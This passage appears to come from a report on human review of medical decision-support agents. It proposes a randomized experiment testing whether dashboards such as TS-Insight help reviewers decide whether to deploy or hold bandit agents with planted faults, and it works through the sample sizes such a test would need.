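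A 2016 US law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that health professionals can independently review the basis for each recommendation, so they need not rely primarily on the software. According to *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, however, Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance classifies systems like the AI Clinician as regulated devices. The FDA revised its guidance in January 2026, but the condition still applies because it is in the law itself.

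Neither law sets a minimum for how often reviewers must catch a faulty agent, so a company could provide all the required information in a display that nobody can use to tell a good agent from a bad one.

### A test of the deployment decision

In a direct test, each reviewer would see the record of one agent and answer "deploy" or "hold". Half the reviewers, chosen at random, would see the record in a dashboard, and the others would see the same record as logs and summary statistics. Half of the agents would be sound and half would have a planted fault, and reviewers wouldn't know the proportion. The researchers would establish the right answer by running each agent on many simulated patients whom the reviewers never see.

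Some faults should be visible in the trace, such as swapped success and failure counts. Others should leave it looking normal, such as a reward given when the patient opens the pill bottle, even if they don't take the tablet. Some of the sound agents should look suspicious, for instance because many winning draws fall outside the shaded band, which is normal with nine similar arms.

The researchers would have to report both kinds of error, as these invented results show.

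| Display | Faulty agents held | Sound agents deployed | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logs and statistics | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| A dashboard that helps people tell agents apart | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| A dashboard that makes people suspicious | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| A dashboard that reassures people | 40% | 80% | 60% |

The suspicious and reassured reviewers have the same overall score as the reviewers with logs. But suspicious reviewers would keep many useful agents from patients, while reassured ones would approve most of the faulty agents. Which is worse depends on how common faults are and how much harm each kind of error does.

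To detect a rise in correct decisions from 60% to 75%, with 80% power at the 5% significance level, each group needs

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\left[0.60 \times 0.40 + 0.75 \times 0.25\right]}{(0.75 - 0.60)^2} \approx 149$$

reviewers with one decision each. The 1.96 corresponds to the significance level and the 0.84 to the power. That is about 150 per group, or 300 in all.

However, only about 75 reviewers in each group would see a faulty agent. If the dashboard raised the share of faulty agents held from 60% to 75%, the experiment would have about a 50% chance of detecting it. To measure each kind of error with 80% power, researchers would need about 300 reviewers per group.

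They could recruit fewer people by asking each to judge several agents. With $m$ decisions per person and a correlation of $\rho$ between one person's answers, the number of reviewers per group is approximately

$$150 \times \frac{1 + (m-1)\rho}{m}$$

If each reviewer assesses six agents, the experiment would need 38 reviewers at a correlation of 0.1 and 63 at a correlation of 0.3. It would also need many different agents overall, or its result might apply only to a few faults.

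Recruiting doctors for such a test seems feasible, since Sivaraman and colleagues collected their 228 complete responses in about seven weeks. People who can read a bandit's logs are harder to find, so a test with developers would probably need several decisions from each person.

Reviewers should also write down why they held back an agent, since they may reject a faulty one for an irrelevant reason. A third group could receive the results of automatic tests. If a dashboard helped only with faults that these tests also catch, a hospital would do better to run the tests.

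### The study proposed for TS-Insight

In the version of the thesis posted in February 2026, Vares proposes a controlled study of TS-Insight with three hypotheses:

- Users find implementation errors, such as a wrong discount or count, faster and more accurately than with logs alone.
- They classify a choice as exploration or exploitation more accurately than with a plot of posterior means.
- They notice changes in the arms' performance, and arms that the agent has neglected, earlier than with summaries of how often it chose each arm.

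Each participant would do tasks under all the conditions, and the researchers would measure their time, errors and mental workload. None of the hypotheses concerns the decision to deploy an agent.

The hypothesis about implementation errors comes closest to testing whether displays improve decisions. But a participant could verify every count correctly and still approve an agent with a harmful reward. The outline also doesn't mention agents without errors, so the study might not show how often people see faults that aren't there.

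Testing the hypothesis about exploration would show even less about whether TS-Insight helps. Whether a choice is labeled exploration depends only on the posterior means and the arm the agent chose, so anyone who knows both can classify the choice without the draws that TS-Insight adds. If the comparison plot doesn't mark the chosen arm, people using TS-Insight would do better simply because it shows them which arm that was.

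Spotting a neglected arm early is more useful to an operator, provided that the operator then judges correctly whether to intervene.

Vares could test deployment decisions in the same study by adding traces from sound agents and asking participants whether to deploy or hold each agent. Each participant would use both TS-Insight and the simpler displays, so they would need to see different agents in each display. Otherwise, someone who found a fault in the logs could recognize it in TS-Insight, which would make TS-Insight look better than it is.
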